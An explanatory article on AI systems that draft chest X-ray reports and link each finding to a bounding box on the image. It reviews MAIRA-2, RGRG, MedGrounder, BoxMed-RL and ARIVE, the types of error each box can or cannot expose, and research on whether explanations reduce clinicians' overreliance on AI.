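# Whether Linking AI-Written Medical Findings to Image Regions Helps Clinicians Check Them

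## What does it mean to tie a medical claim to an image region?

A radiology report is a doctor's written account of a medical image, such as a chest X-ray. A finding is one observation about the image, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Some AI systems now draft these reports, and a few also draw a rectangle, called a bounding box or just a box, on the image for each abnormality they describe, so that a reader can see which part of the image a sentence refers to. Grounding means linking text to the image region it describes.

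Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, presented what they believed to be the first model that writes a full description of a chest X-ray and links each finding to the image with boxes. They expected the boxes to make the text easier to verify. They scored the model's output but did not test whether the boxes helped clinicians check it.

### From image to signed report

Chest X-ray reports follow a rough template. The Indication gives the reason for the examination, the Technique lists the views and sometimes the patient's position, and the Comparison records whether the radiologist consulted earlier images. The Findings follow with the detailed observations, and usually an Impression gives the conclusion. The models relevant here write the Findings. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) write in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* that this section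 covers normal and abnormal observations and devices such as catheters and breathing tubes, along with location, severity and any change since the last examination. Their stock text for a normal examination makes four claims, none of them tied to a particular spot on the image: clear lungs, a normal outline of the heart and the tissue around it, no air around the lungs, and no fluid around the lungs.

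A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. One example is MAIRA-X, which drafts chest X-ray reports and which Sharma and colleagues built at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic from 2.4 million of the clinic's chest X-ray studies. An image encoder divides the X-ray into 1,369 small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small adapter network converts those lists into the form in which a language model handles words. The language model receives them together with the Indication, the previous report and, where they exist, a side view and an earlier image. It then generates the Findings one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the images and the text so far. The model learned to do this by predicting the next token in radiologists' reports.

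That procedure does not compare a finished sentence with the image, and a model can learn to write like a radiologist without making the observations a radiologist would. Bannur and colleagues trained one version of MAIRA-2 without access to earlier examinations. It still described change since an earlier examination at close to the usual rate for that collection of reports, about 75%.

So somebody has to check the draft report, which an AI system writes for a clinician to review, edit and sign. In US hospitals, federal regulations require the radiologist or other practitioner who performs the service to sign the reports of his or her interpretations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Hospitals also set their own rules. The University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023) requires a radiologist to sign every report before it leaves the department, to verify that it is accurate. The American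 College of Radiology (ACR) reserves interpretation for physicians wherever it appears in the report, though the passage is about nurses and technologists, not software. There are exceptions outside the US. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, describes a European certification of September 2026 that lets software from the company Vara report normal breast-screening examinations without a radiologist's direct review.

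Companies developing report-drafting software for the American market still have radiologists sign the reports. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray text, has a "breakthrough" designation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up a device's review but does not permit its sale. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for that company's drafting software. It noted that the FDA had not cleared the product and that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report.

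Clinicians must do this checking, but it is much less clear how well they do it. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. In 66 studies, the software produced its text alone and the assessment came afterwards. Clinicians worked with the AI text while drafting in only 15. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on both safety and workload as very low, and concluded that clinicians should supervise any use.

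### What there is to catch

A false finding is one that the text reports but that is not in the image. Many papers call this a hallucination, and Huang and colleagues count it as an error of commission. An omission is a finding that is in the image but missing from the text. A sentence may also report a real finding but get its location, severity or cause wrong, for example by placing it in the right lung when it is in the left.

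Sharma and colleagues' evaluation of MAIRA-X gives an idea of how common such errors are in a recent system. They took 600 chest X-ray studies from one Mayo Clinic site. Half reflected the mix of patients the hospital expected to use the system for, and the other half all showed at least one line or tube, with rare and misplaced ones over-represented. Each study had two reports, one originally written by a radiologist and one generated by MAIRA-X. Nine radiologists, six senior and three in their third year of residency, reviewed the reports, with two seniors and a resident assigned to each report. They saw the current images, any earlier ones, and the report split into sentences, but didn't know whether a radiologist or MAIRA-X had written it.

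A problem counted as a sentence error if reviewers could fix it by changing or deleting an existing sentence, and as an omission if the report needed a new one. Sentence errors included false findings, wrong or missing locations, wrong severities, wrongly inferred causes, and negative statements that should have been positive. Reviewers marked each error as clinically significant ("critical") or not, and were told to ignore style. After dropping 39 studies with incomplete reviews, the researchers had 561 studies and 1,683 reviews of each kind of report.

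| Reviewers' verdict | AI-generated reports | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sentence error | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| At least one critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| No change needed | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The drafts come close to the radiologists' own reports on sentence errors, and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap in omissions is larger. This matters because each box is attached to a sentence, so an omitted finding can't have a box. The rates would be somewhat lower on an ordinary mix of patients, since both kinds of report did worse on the half of the sample chosen for its lines and tubes.

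At the sentence level, however, reviewers accepted 97.4% of the AI-generated sentences without changes, compared with 97.7% of the original ones. A clinician checking such drafts would therefore find roughly one faulty sentence in every 38. Since most of the work is confirming correct sentences, the value of any checking aid depends on how well it helps clinicians catch the rare faulty one.

In over 80% of cases, for both kinds of report, only one of the three reviewers flagged the error. When the three most senior radiologists reviewed every error that anyone had called critical and decided by majority, the share of reports with a critical error fell to 3.1% for the AI and 1.2% for the originals. Part of the disagreement is presumably about thresholds, such as whether a faint streak is worth mentioning. But even specialists looking at the images don't fully agree on which sentences are false,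 so there is no perfectly clear standard for which ones a clinician should reject.

The study also measured little about how people check findings. The reviewers' only task was to find errors, whereas a radiologist with a full worklist has other things to do and may know that the draft comes from software. Sharma and colleagues did not record reading times or test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. They nonetheless expect radiologists to verify every finding independently before signing.

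### What a box adds to a sentence

Bannur and colleagues use "grounded report" to mean a report whose Findings are a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and linked to zero or more boxes on the image. The top-left and bottom-right corners define each box. Bannur and colleagues told the people who drew boxes for the training data to include the whole relevant region and as little else as possible.

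The "zero or more" in the definition is important because only some of the claims in a report can be tied to a region. A sentence gets no box if it says that something is absent ("No pneumothorax") or normal, even if it names an organ with an obvious position ("The cardiac silhouette is normal"). An abnormality spread too widely to mark ("Diffuse opacity") also gets no box.

To prepare training data, the MAIRA-2 team had a language model split reports into single observations and drop clinical speculation. In one set of reports they checked, this step removed over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. A doctor infers pneumonia from a white patch on the image together with other information, and only the patch has a location. A box can show a reader where the patch is, but the reader still has to judge whether it means pneumonia.

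Grounded reporting differs from phrase grounding, in which a system takes an image and a phrase it did not write and returns the region the phrase describes. The finding is usually assumed to be present, so the region indicates where the finding would be but is poor evidence that it is there.

Several other things that AI systems offer as support for their output resemble a box and work differently:

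- A heatmap is a coloured overlay meant to show which pixels influenced a model's output. Software computes it from the workings of the model. A box in a grounded report is part of the output, a further claim about where the finding lies, and it can be well placed even if the model relied on something else. Faithfulness is the name for the separate property that a marked region is the one the output in fact depended on.
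- A written rationale gives reasons in words, for instance that a thin line runs parallel to the chest wall with no lung markings beyond it. This can tell the reader what to look for, but it adds more sentences from the same source, each of which also needs checking.
- A citation leads to a text that somebody else wrote, such as a guideline or an earlier report. The reader can compare two pieces of language. An image region contains no statement to compare with, so a box is only as useful as the reader's ability to interpret what is inside it.

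Some AI products provide boxes without report sentences. The chest X-ray software described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) detects and localizes suspected abnormalities. A clinician using such a tool judges a mark, whereas a clinician using a grounded report judges a sentence with the help of a mark, and that sentence may include a side, a size and a comparison with last week's image. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions, can test either arrangement, but results from marks beside AI advice apply to boxes beside generated text only by analogy.

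### An invented case

Suppose an AI system drafts three sentences about the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough and a fever. The first, "left lower lobe consolidation", means that fluid or other material has filled the air spaces in the lower part of the left lung, and the system links it to a box over that area. The second, "small right apical pneumothorax", means that there is a little air between the top of the right lung and the chest wall, and it also has a box over the area it describes. The third, "heart size is normal", has no box.

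The draft is correct about the consolidation and the normal heart size, but there is no pneumothorax. A fold of skin pressed against the detector left a line that resembles the edge of a partly collapsed lung. The draft also omits a nodule, a small round spot that could be an early cancer, behind the heart, where the heart's shadow hides most of the lung. A perfect reader would accept the first and third sentences, delete the second and add a fourth about the nodule. In the MAIRA-X study's terms, the draft contains one sentence error and one omission.

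Both mistakes involve places that are hard to inspect. Bannur and colleagues draw on earlier interviews with radiologists and other clinicians, which found that radiologists can usually locate a finding from the words alone, but have more trouble when it is small or overlaps other structures. Their examples are a small pneumothorax and a mass behind the heart. The box over the right lung shows the reader where the suspicious line is. Only an experiment can show whether the reader then recognises the line as a skin fold or accepts the box's "pneumothorax" label.

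Testing whether boxes help means comparing how similar clinicians check the same draft with and without its boxes. One measure is how often they accept the true sentences and reject the false ones. Both rates are needed, because boxes that merely made clinicians more trusting would lead them to accept more false sentences as well as more true ones. Another measure is time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, remarks in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every detection and decide which ones are real. Boxes might shorten that search, or add one more thing to inspect per sentence. The comparison should also cover how clinicians examine the rest of the image. For example, a clinician who has looked inside two boxes, at the bottom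 of one lung and the top of the other, might be more or less likely to look behind the heart.

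## How do report generators attach boxes to their sentences?

A system can draw a box before writing the sentence, along with it, or after finishing the whole report. The order matters to a clinician checking the report because it affects what the box marks and whether a mistake in the text can carry over into the box.

### Locating the anatomy, then describing it

Tanida, Müller and colleagues (2023) took the box-first route in *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*. Their system, RGRG, works with 29 anatomical regions of the chest, such as the right lung, the left lower lung zone and the outline of the heart. It produces a report in four steps:

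1. An object detector, a network that finds and outlines things in pictures, proposes many boxes and scores each one against the 29 regions. RGRG keeps the best box for each region and drops any region the detector can't find.
2. A yes-or-no classifier selects the regions that need a sentence, typically a handful.
3. A language model, GPT-2, writes a sentence or two about each selected region. Its input is a list of 1,024 numbers summarising that region, and it handles every region separately.
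4. The software looks for sentences that are nearly the same, deletes the shorter of each pair and joins the rest into a report.

During training, another classifier learns to tell normal regions from abnormal ones. This adds more information about disease to the numerical summaries that the language model receives.

Tanida and colleagues trained RGRG on 166,512 X-rays from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset in which software had outlined the 29 regions and matched each report's sentences to them. The dataset has no boxes around diseases, so an RGRG box marks an anatomical region and would sit in much the same place whether that region was diseased or healthy.

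RGRG can box normal anatomy as well as abnormal anatomy. For the invented patient with a cough and a fever, it could put a box around the heart beside "heart size is normal". Sentences that rule something out can also get boxes, because Chest ImaGenome links them to regions too. RGRG needs the deletion step because a disease that spreads across several regions can produce a similar sentence for each one. According to Bannur and colleagues, this approach is also difficult because one sentence in a radiologist's report may describe several findings and so belong to several regions. MAIRA-2 avoids this by limiting each sentence to one finding.

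RGRG also lets a radiologist pick one of the outlined regions, or draw a box by hand, and the language model writes about that area. Someone concerned about the space behind the heart could ask for a sentence on it, though the sentence might be wrong.

### Writing words and coordinates together

MAIRA-2 generates boxes with the same language model that writes its sentences, without a separate detector. Bannur and colleagues added 100 tokens for horizontal positions and 100 for vertical ones to the model's vocabulary, which divides the image into a 100 by 100 grid. After a sentence, the model can produce four position tokens, two for the top-left corner of a box and two for the bottom-right. It can then add another box or go on to the next sentence. It generates position tokens the same way it generates words, so each box depends partly on the sentence before it. It doesn't zoom in on the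 area or give a confidence score for the box.

These boxes are meant to mark the abnormality itself. Of the 510,848 reports in the training data, 72,226 (14%) came with boxes that people had drawn around findings. Some of these reports came from *PadChest-GR* (2024), a public dataset built for grounded reporting. The reports without boxes trained the model only to write text.

A MAIRA-2 sentence without a box may still describe something visible, because the instructions told annotators to leave some things unboxed. They were to draw nothing for a finding visible only in the side view, since MAIRA-2's boxes all refer to the front view. For a finding in several places, they were to draw a box around each, or a single box if the places were close together, for instance in one lobe of a lung. Misplaced tubes counted as findings, as did wear and tear of the spine even in old patients, but correctly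 placed tubes and healed fractures did not.

The largest group of annotated reports (60,463) came from an earlier round with slightly different guidelines, which led to fewer and larger boxes, especially for findings on both sides of the chest. A model trained on both sets has to reproduce two conventions for drawing boxes.

Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2* shows the output for a patient who was short of breath. The sentence "There is a large right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung) comes with a box from (0.055, 0.275) to (0.445, 0.665). The first number in each pair is the distance from the left edge of the image, as a fraction of its width, and the second is the distance from the top, as a fraction of its height. The other four sentences, which describe normal anatomy or rule out a pneumothorax, have no boxes.

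The same model can also do phrase grounding. Given this image and the words "Pleural effusion", it returned a flatter box, from (0.025, 0.345) to (0.425, 0.575). The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. These two boxes have an IoU of about 0.54, although the model, the patient and the finding were the same.

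In this format, the invented draft might look as follows:

| Sentence | Top-left corner | Bottom-right corner |
|---|---|---|
| There is left lower lobe consolidation. | (0.58, 0.56) | (0.85, 0.80) |
| There is a small right apical pneumothorax. | (0.17, 0.08) | (0.40, 0.24) |
| The heart size is normal. | None | None |

A chest X-ray shows the patient as if facing the reader, so the left lung is on the right of the picture. If a model correctly reports a consolidation but mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, the coordinates for both findings look equally exact. MAIRA-2 works on a cropped, square version of the X-ray, so software has to convert the coordinates before drawing the boxes on the full image. Otherwise, a correct box can appear in the wrong place.

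### Adding boxes to a finished report

In *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson separated writing the report from attaching boxes to its sentences. Another system drafts the report, software splits it into sentences, and their model, MedGrounder, receives each sentence together with the image.

One part of MedGrounder encodes the image and another encodes the sentence. A third combines the two encodings and outputs five candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. MedGrounder discards candidates that score below 0.8 and merges any remaining ones that overlap, so a sentence can end up with no box, one box or several. Earlier phrase-grounding models mostly returned one box per phrase, even for negative findings such as "No pneumothorax".

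The training had two stages. Zhang and colleagues began with Chest ImaGenome, the dataset behind RGRG, but had to clean it first. The dataset attached 26 boxes to one five-sentence report. It linked a sentence ruling out fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and fluid in the lungs to six regions, including both whole lungs. Zhang and colleagues removed the boxes from normal and negated sentences, and had a language model choose the most specific regions for the rest. This left the report with two boxes, both on one sentence, and cut the number of boxes in the dataset from about 2.4 million to 427,000.

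The cleaned boxes still marked anatomy, so in the second stage Zhang and colleagues trained the model on boxes that experts had drawn around findings. This stage used only about 8,100 annotated phrases, compared with MAIRA-2's 72,000 annotated reports.

The cleaning greatly reduced the number of boxes put on negated and normal sentences, which should have none. After training on the original Chest ImaGenome alone, the model put a box on every such sentence in PadChest-GR. After training on the cleaned version, it left 86.5% of them without a box, and the second stage raised that to about 90%. MAIRA-2 left 91% without a box on the same test.

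The first stage also seems to have affected the finished model's performance. MedGrounder does best on findings that fill a standard anatomical region, such as an enlarged heart. It has trouble with nodules and rib fractures, which can appear almost anywhere. For these, it tends to spread several low-confidence boxes across the possible locations.

A separate model such as MedGrounder works with any report generator, so a hospital could add one to drafting software it already uses without retraining that software. MedGrounder is also quick, taking 73 milliseconds per image. Together with a small report generator called CXRMate-RRG24, it produced a grounded report in about 0.22 seconds, compared with 1.23 seconds for MAIRA-2.

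### Why the design matters for checking

A box helps a reader find something only if it gives a more precise location than the sentence does. Suppose RGRG attached the false pneumothorax to the whole right lung, with a box from (0.12, 0.08) to (0.46, 0.78). That box would cover about 24% of the image, more than six times the area of the one in the table. It would be less specific than the sentence, since "right apical" already means the top of that lung. If RGRG used its smaller region for the top of the lung, the box would match the words but add little.

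Training on boxes around findings should help the boxes fit tightly, but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Bannur and colleagues' examples, MAIRA-2 correctly reported a small amount of fluid in the minor fissure, a narrow gap between two lobes of the right lung. The fluid was a thin line in the middle of a much larger box, which the radiologist reviewing the case thought was too big.

The more serious problem is that the box may repeat the sentence's mistake. When MAIRA-2 produces coordinates for the invented pneumothorax, its input already includes the words "right apical pneumothorax", which are nearly enough on their own to place the box. A model that has learned where such pneumothoraces usually lie could mark the top of the right lung even if the image showed nothing unusual there.

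Bannur and colleagues found that MAIRA-2 often attached boxes to incorrect sentences. They describe a patient whose Indication mentioned a previous pneumothorax. MAIRA-2 wrote that the pneumothorax had cleared, although it had no earlier image for comparison, and drew a box around the entire right lung. They think the statement probably came from the Indication. If so, the box linked a region of the image to a claim taken from the paperwork.

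MedGrounder is closer to a second opinion because it is a separate model that processes the image afresh, but it also takes the sentence as input and relies partly on its wording. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently finds the right place when the phrase names one, as in "left lower lung", and can struggle with phrases that don't give a side, such as "small to moderate apical pneumothorax". Its training sentences came from radiologists' reports on the same images, so it had few false findings to learn from. It learned to draw no box for "no pneumothorax", which is different from drawing no box when the text reports a pneumothorax that isn't there. Its confidence score might fall then, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

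RGRG is the exception because its detector finishes before the language model starts, so a false sentence cannot move its box. But the sentence can still be false when the box is correct. For example, RGRG could outline the top of the right lung perfectly and still report a pneumothorax that isn't there.

### Rewarding good boxes and looking again

Later systems try to tie the text more closely to the image during training. In *Reason Like a Radiologist*, Jing, Lee and colleagues (2025) built BoxMed-RL on a small general-purpose vision-language model. They first trained it to reason in fixed steps from a finding to one of 14 disease categories, and then to one of 12 anatomical regions. For example, "Lungs are low in volume" leads to atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and then to the whole lung.

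They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on the IoU between the model's box and a reference box. Finally, they froze the model and trained a small add-on to write fluent reports.

This reward penalises a model that writes about the right lung but draws the box on the left one. But since the boxes follow anatomical regions, a model can earn much of the reward by learning which region goes with which phrase and what that region looks like, without learning to recognise the disease. For a finding assigned to the whole lung, the reward is a very weak test of whether the finding is real.

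*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a system that instead uses boxes to inspect the X-ray before writing the report. ARIVE starts with the whole X-ray, then generates a box around a region to inspect. The software cuts out that part of the image, encodes it and feeds it back into the language model, which writes an interpretation and either requests another region or finishes the inspection. The model then writes the report with all the crops and interpretations still in its input.

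Huang, Lin and colleagues' system attaches boxes to steps in its reasoning, so a reader has to trace a sentence in the report back to the step it came from. The boxes mark the same 29 anatomical regions as in RGRG. To train the system, the researchers had a language model rewrite radiologists' reports as 159,416 step-by-step examinations, averaging nearly six region inspections each. The model worked backwards from finished reports, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a record of how radiologists think. They then applied reinforcement learning with four rewards: one for accurate boxes, one for correct findings in the reasoning, and two for the content of the final report.

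ARIVE crops the image region inside a box and uses it as input for the text that follows, whereas MAIRA-2's boxes do not have this role. Cropping does not prevent errors. In one case, ARIVE inspected the heart, called it mildly enlarged and repeated this in the report, although the radiologist's report did not mention an enlarged heart. A reader could trace the claim to the reasoning step where it first appeared and look at the image region beside it, but the reasoning and the report agreed with each other. Such agreement was typical, as the preceding reasoning fully supported 95.8% of 597 claims checked from ARIVE's reports. It shows that a claim follows from the reasoning, but not that the claim is true.

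### Does training with boxes make the text more accurate?

Training MAIRA-2 with boxes apparently didn't teach it to describe images better, which would have been a benefit even if clinicians never looked at the boxes. Bannur and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model with and without the box data, then compared the ordinary reports each one wrote. The F1 score, which penalises both false and missed findings, averaged 42.7 out of 100 across 14 common observations with the box data and 41.8 without, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Most of the other measures also differed little.

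Ordinary reports helped the model write grounded reports, rather than the reverse. Training only on reports with boxes lowered the F1 score for grounded reports from 40.9 to 19.6, and the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supported fell from 73.5% to 68.9%. This isn't surprising, since ordinary reports made up most of the training data, but it suggests that examples of good reporting are at least as important for a grounded report as examples of good boxes.

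Asking the trained model for boxes doesn't seem to change the overall accuracy of its text. Zhang and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 on PadChest-GR with boxes (grounded) and without them (ungrounded), and its sentences scored 53.9 and 53.7, respectively, for agreement with the radiologists' reports. Individual reports can still differ. For the patient with the pleural effusion, the ungrounded report also mentioned partial collapse at the base of the right lung and surgical clips in the abdomen, which the grounded report left out. Microsoft Research attributes such differences to the different mix of data in the grounded training examples. This is only one example, but it means a fair test of boxes should show clinicians the same text with and without them, rather than reports from the two modes.

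Aas-Alas, Albiol and Paredes (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Does Grounding Improve Radiology Report Generation?*, also on PadChest-GR. They gave their model boxes around anatomical regions and abnormalities as input, and its reports improved on measures of wording and clinical content. Partial or inaccurate boxes also helped. The model did best when it received the full image together with a mask showing the boxed areas.

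Here the boxes are input to the model, whereas MAIRA-2 produces them as part of its output. A box around an abnormality indicates both its presence and its location, which is a good part of what the report must contain. In a hospital, a person or another program would have to supply that information first. The experiment shows that a model can use a location it is given, but not that having to produce one makes its reports more accurate.

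ARIVE falls between the two because it generates its own boxes and then uses what is inside them. Huang, Lin and colleagues compared four versions of the system on a large public set of chest X-rays. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings in a report, and the relations between them, match the radiologist's version. GREEN weighs matching findings against clinically significant errors. Higher scores are better on both.

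| Training | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.243 | 0.335 |
| Reports and written reasoning | 0.227 | 0.314 |
| Reports and reasoning with image crops | 0.236 | 0.320 |
| The same, with the four rewards (ARIVE) | 0.271 | 0.360 |

Adding crops made the reasoning more useful, but the reports still scored below those of the version that did no reasoning. The system outscored that version only when the four rewards were added, and only one of those concerns boxes. To separate the rewards' effects, Huang, Lin and colleagues removed one at a time and tested the system on abnormal X-rays. Without the box reward, every measure fell, although report accuracy dropped only slightly, from an F1 score of 0.408 to 0.396 over 14 observations. The box reward therefore seems to have helped the text somewhat.

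Removing a reward for correct findings in the final report improved the boxes but made the reports worse. Average IoU rose from 0.474 to 0.493, while a version of the F1 score that gives common findings more weight fell from 0.545 to 0.526.

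## Why should a box make a sentence easier to check, and which errors can it expose?

To check a sentence in a draft report, a reader finds the part of the image it describes, then judges whether the description fits. With a box, the reader can skip most of the first step. For example, a reader who doubts "small right apical pneumothorax" can go straight to a small patch of the image instead of tracing the upper edge of the lung to look for a very thin line.

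A location also makes a sentence easier to refute. If a system writes only "there is a nodule in the left lung", a reader who sees no nodule can't be sure the sentence is wrong, since a rib or the heart might be hiding it. If the system also draws a box, a reader who finds only normal lung inside it has good reason to reject the finding. The part of the X-ray inside the box is also independent evidence, because the model didn't produce the image.

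Tanida and colleagues wrote that their boxes let radiologists "easily verify the correctness of each generated sentence", which might increase trust in the model. Bannur and colleagues called the benefit a hypothesis. They also suggested that boxes might speed up review and make reports more usable for clinicians who aren't radiologists, or even for patients. By November 2026, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, were stating as fact that people can verify a report more easily when each finding points to its image region. As evidence, they cited only the two earlier papers, RGRG and MAIRA-2, neither of which measured how well anyone checks a report.

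### When explanations help

Fok and Weld (2023) give a more general theory behind this argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations often fail to improve the decisions of people who take advice from AI because an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the advice.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the gain also appeared when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so the outcomes may have influenced their judgments. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and questions about text, not medical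 images.

One of their examples is an AI that advises whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line to check that it reaches the exit. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have another.

The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to pan the film. Similarly, a box around a large pleural effusion is enough for a reader who knows what fluid looks like on an X-ray to check the finding. A box around a faint shadow often isn't enough, since the shadow's meaning may depend on the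 rest of the image or on the patient's history.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. They tested this on 340 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted.

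The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 mazes. It did reduce how often they accepted wrong answers on 50 by 50 mazes. In further experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned more money.

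If radiologists behave similarly, boxes should help most with findings that are hard to locate but easy to judge once located. A small rib fracture might be the best example. Boxes should help less with a large effusion, which is easy to locate anyway, or with a skin fold that resembles a pneumothorax, which is hard to judge even after the reader has found it.

However, mistakes were easier to spot in the mazes than they are in X-rays. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would see the mistake. A box around a false finding may not contain such an obvious sign of the error. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong" and think it is one of the main reasons explanations fail.

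*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can help even when readers can't use it to verify the answer, because it may correlate with the answer being right. For example, if a system tended to draw oversized boxes when its text was wrong, a reader could learn to be suspicious of large boxes without being able to verify what was in them. That seems possible, but the reader would need feedback on many reports to learn the pattern.

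### Which errors a box exposes

*ReXErr* (2024), which describes a method for inserting realistic errors into radiology reports, includes most of the kinds of error that reviewers marked in the MAIRA-X study. It also lists two kinds that involve earlier images: comparisons that the radiologist didn't make, and missing comparisons.

The table applies most of these to the invented draft, with some sentences changed to produce errors that the original didn't contain.

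| Error | Example | What a box contributes |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | "Small right apical pneumothorax", but the line is a skin fold | Leads the reader to the line, which still needs interpreting |
| Wrong side | "Right lower lobe consolidation", but it is on the left | A lot: the box surrounds clear lung or conflicts with the words |
| Wrong severity | "Extensive consolidation", but it is small | A rough check on extent |
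| Wrong interpretation | "Left lower lobe pneumonia", but part of the lung has collapsed | Shows the shadow but not its cause |
| Wrong comparison | "The consolidation has worsened", but there is no earlier image | Almost nothing |
| False negative statement | "Heart size is normal", but the heart is enlarged | Usually no box |
| Omission | No mention of the nodule behind the heart | No box |

A box exposes some false findings more easily than others. A model may report something that has no basis in the image, such as a pneumothorax picked up from the patient's paperwork. The box then contains ordinary lung, and a quick look may be enough to reject the sentence. Or the model may misread a real feature, like the skin fold, and the box then leads the reader to the same misleading line. To catch this error, the reader has to know and look for clues such as the fine markings of the lung, which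 continue beyond a skin fold but stop at the edge of a collapsed lung.

Naming the wrong side is probably the easiest error to expose, because the box will either surround healthy lung or surround the real abnormality and contradict the words. Smaller errors of location are harder to expose. When a radiologist reviewed 20 MAIRA-2 reports for Bannur and colleagues, one correction changed the stated location of an abnormal patch from the left lower lobe to the lingula, a part of the left upper lobe. The lingula lies in front of the lower lobe, so on a frontal X-ray the same box could fit either description.

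When a sentence describes severity, the size of the box gives some idea of how far a shadow extends, but not how dense it is or how ill the patient is likely to be. Some of the evidence may also lie outside the box. For example, radiologists judge the size of the heart against the width of the chest, which a tight box around the heart leaves out.

A box can be in the right place even when the sentence misinterprets what the box shows. In the same review, MAIRA-2 reported "evidence of cholecystectomy", the removal of the gallbladder. The image showed surgical clips in the abdomen, which meant the patient had had surgery, but not necessarily a cholecystectomy. A box around the clips would have confirmed that they were there, but it might also have made the cholecystectomy look confirmed.

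### Negative, diffuse and comparative statements

One convincing spot is enough to show that a patient has a pneumothorax, but ruling one out means looking along the edges of both lungs. A box for "no pneumothorax" would therefore have to cover the whole area to be searched, and the reader already knows where that is.

Bannur and colleagues give annotators a rule of thumb that an anatomical term counts as a location only if its box would cover less than half the image. By that rule, "Lungs are clear" does not name a location. RGRG can attach boxes to negative sentences, but those boxes show the reader where to search rather than evidence they can recognise.

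A model can wrongly state that a finding is absent. In one published example, MAIRA-2 wrote that there was no focal consolidation, although the radiologist's report implied one in the right lower lobe. A reader who relied on boxes to decide where to look would not have been prompted to check that lobe.

A box also adds little to a diffuse finding. If a haze covers both lungs, a box around both gives no more information than the word "diffuse".

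A reader needs two images to check a statement about change. The instructions for preparing *PadChest-GR* were to keep phrases such as "pleural effusion has increased" because a reader can see the change by comparing two X-rays. Bannur and colleagues' annotators had to mark such findings on both images if an earlier one was available, but MAIRA-2 is prompted for boxes only on the current frontal image. Its box can help a reader confirm that there is an effusion, but not that it has grown. Fok and Weld also illustrate this problem with a maze. If the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect a drawn route to one exit to be little help, whereas routes to all three would make checking easy.

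When a sentence reports that a finding has gone away, the box on the current image should contain nothing abnormal. For "effusion has resolved", the annotators were to mark the effusion on the earlier image and the corresponding place on the current one. A reader who treats a box with no abnormality in it as a sign of error would delete a correct sentence.

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) traces unsupported comparisons, like those MAIRA-2 made when trained without earlier images, to training reports by radiologists who had seen the earlier image. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), clinicians reviewed a small sample of AI reports, covering 22 X-ray examinations, and noted an unsupported comparison in eight and a missed major finding in 15. A box on the current image would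 do little to expose either kind of error.

### How many errors are within reach?

The 20 MAIRA-2 reports give another rough indication. The radiologist made 25 corrections, and 15 of them were for omissions, including three where an existing sentence needed an addition. Going by the annotation rules, only four corrections concerned sentences that should have had a box:

- a description of wear in the spine that left out fractures
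- an effusion that might also have been thickening of the lung's lining
- lung shadows that had "improved", although there was no earlier image
- the abnormal patch assigned to the wrong lobe

None of these errors was an entirely invented finding, which is the kind a box should be best at exposing. But only one radiologist reviewed the reports, and most were of fairly simple cases.

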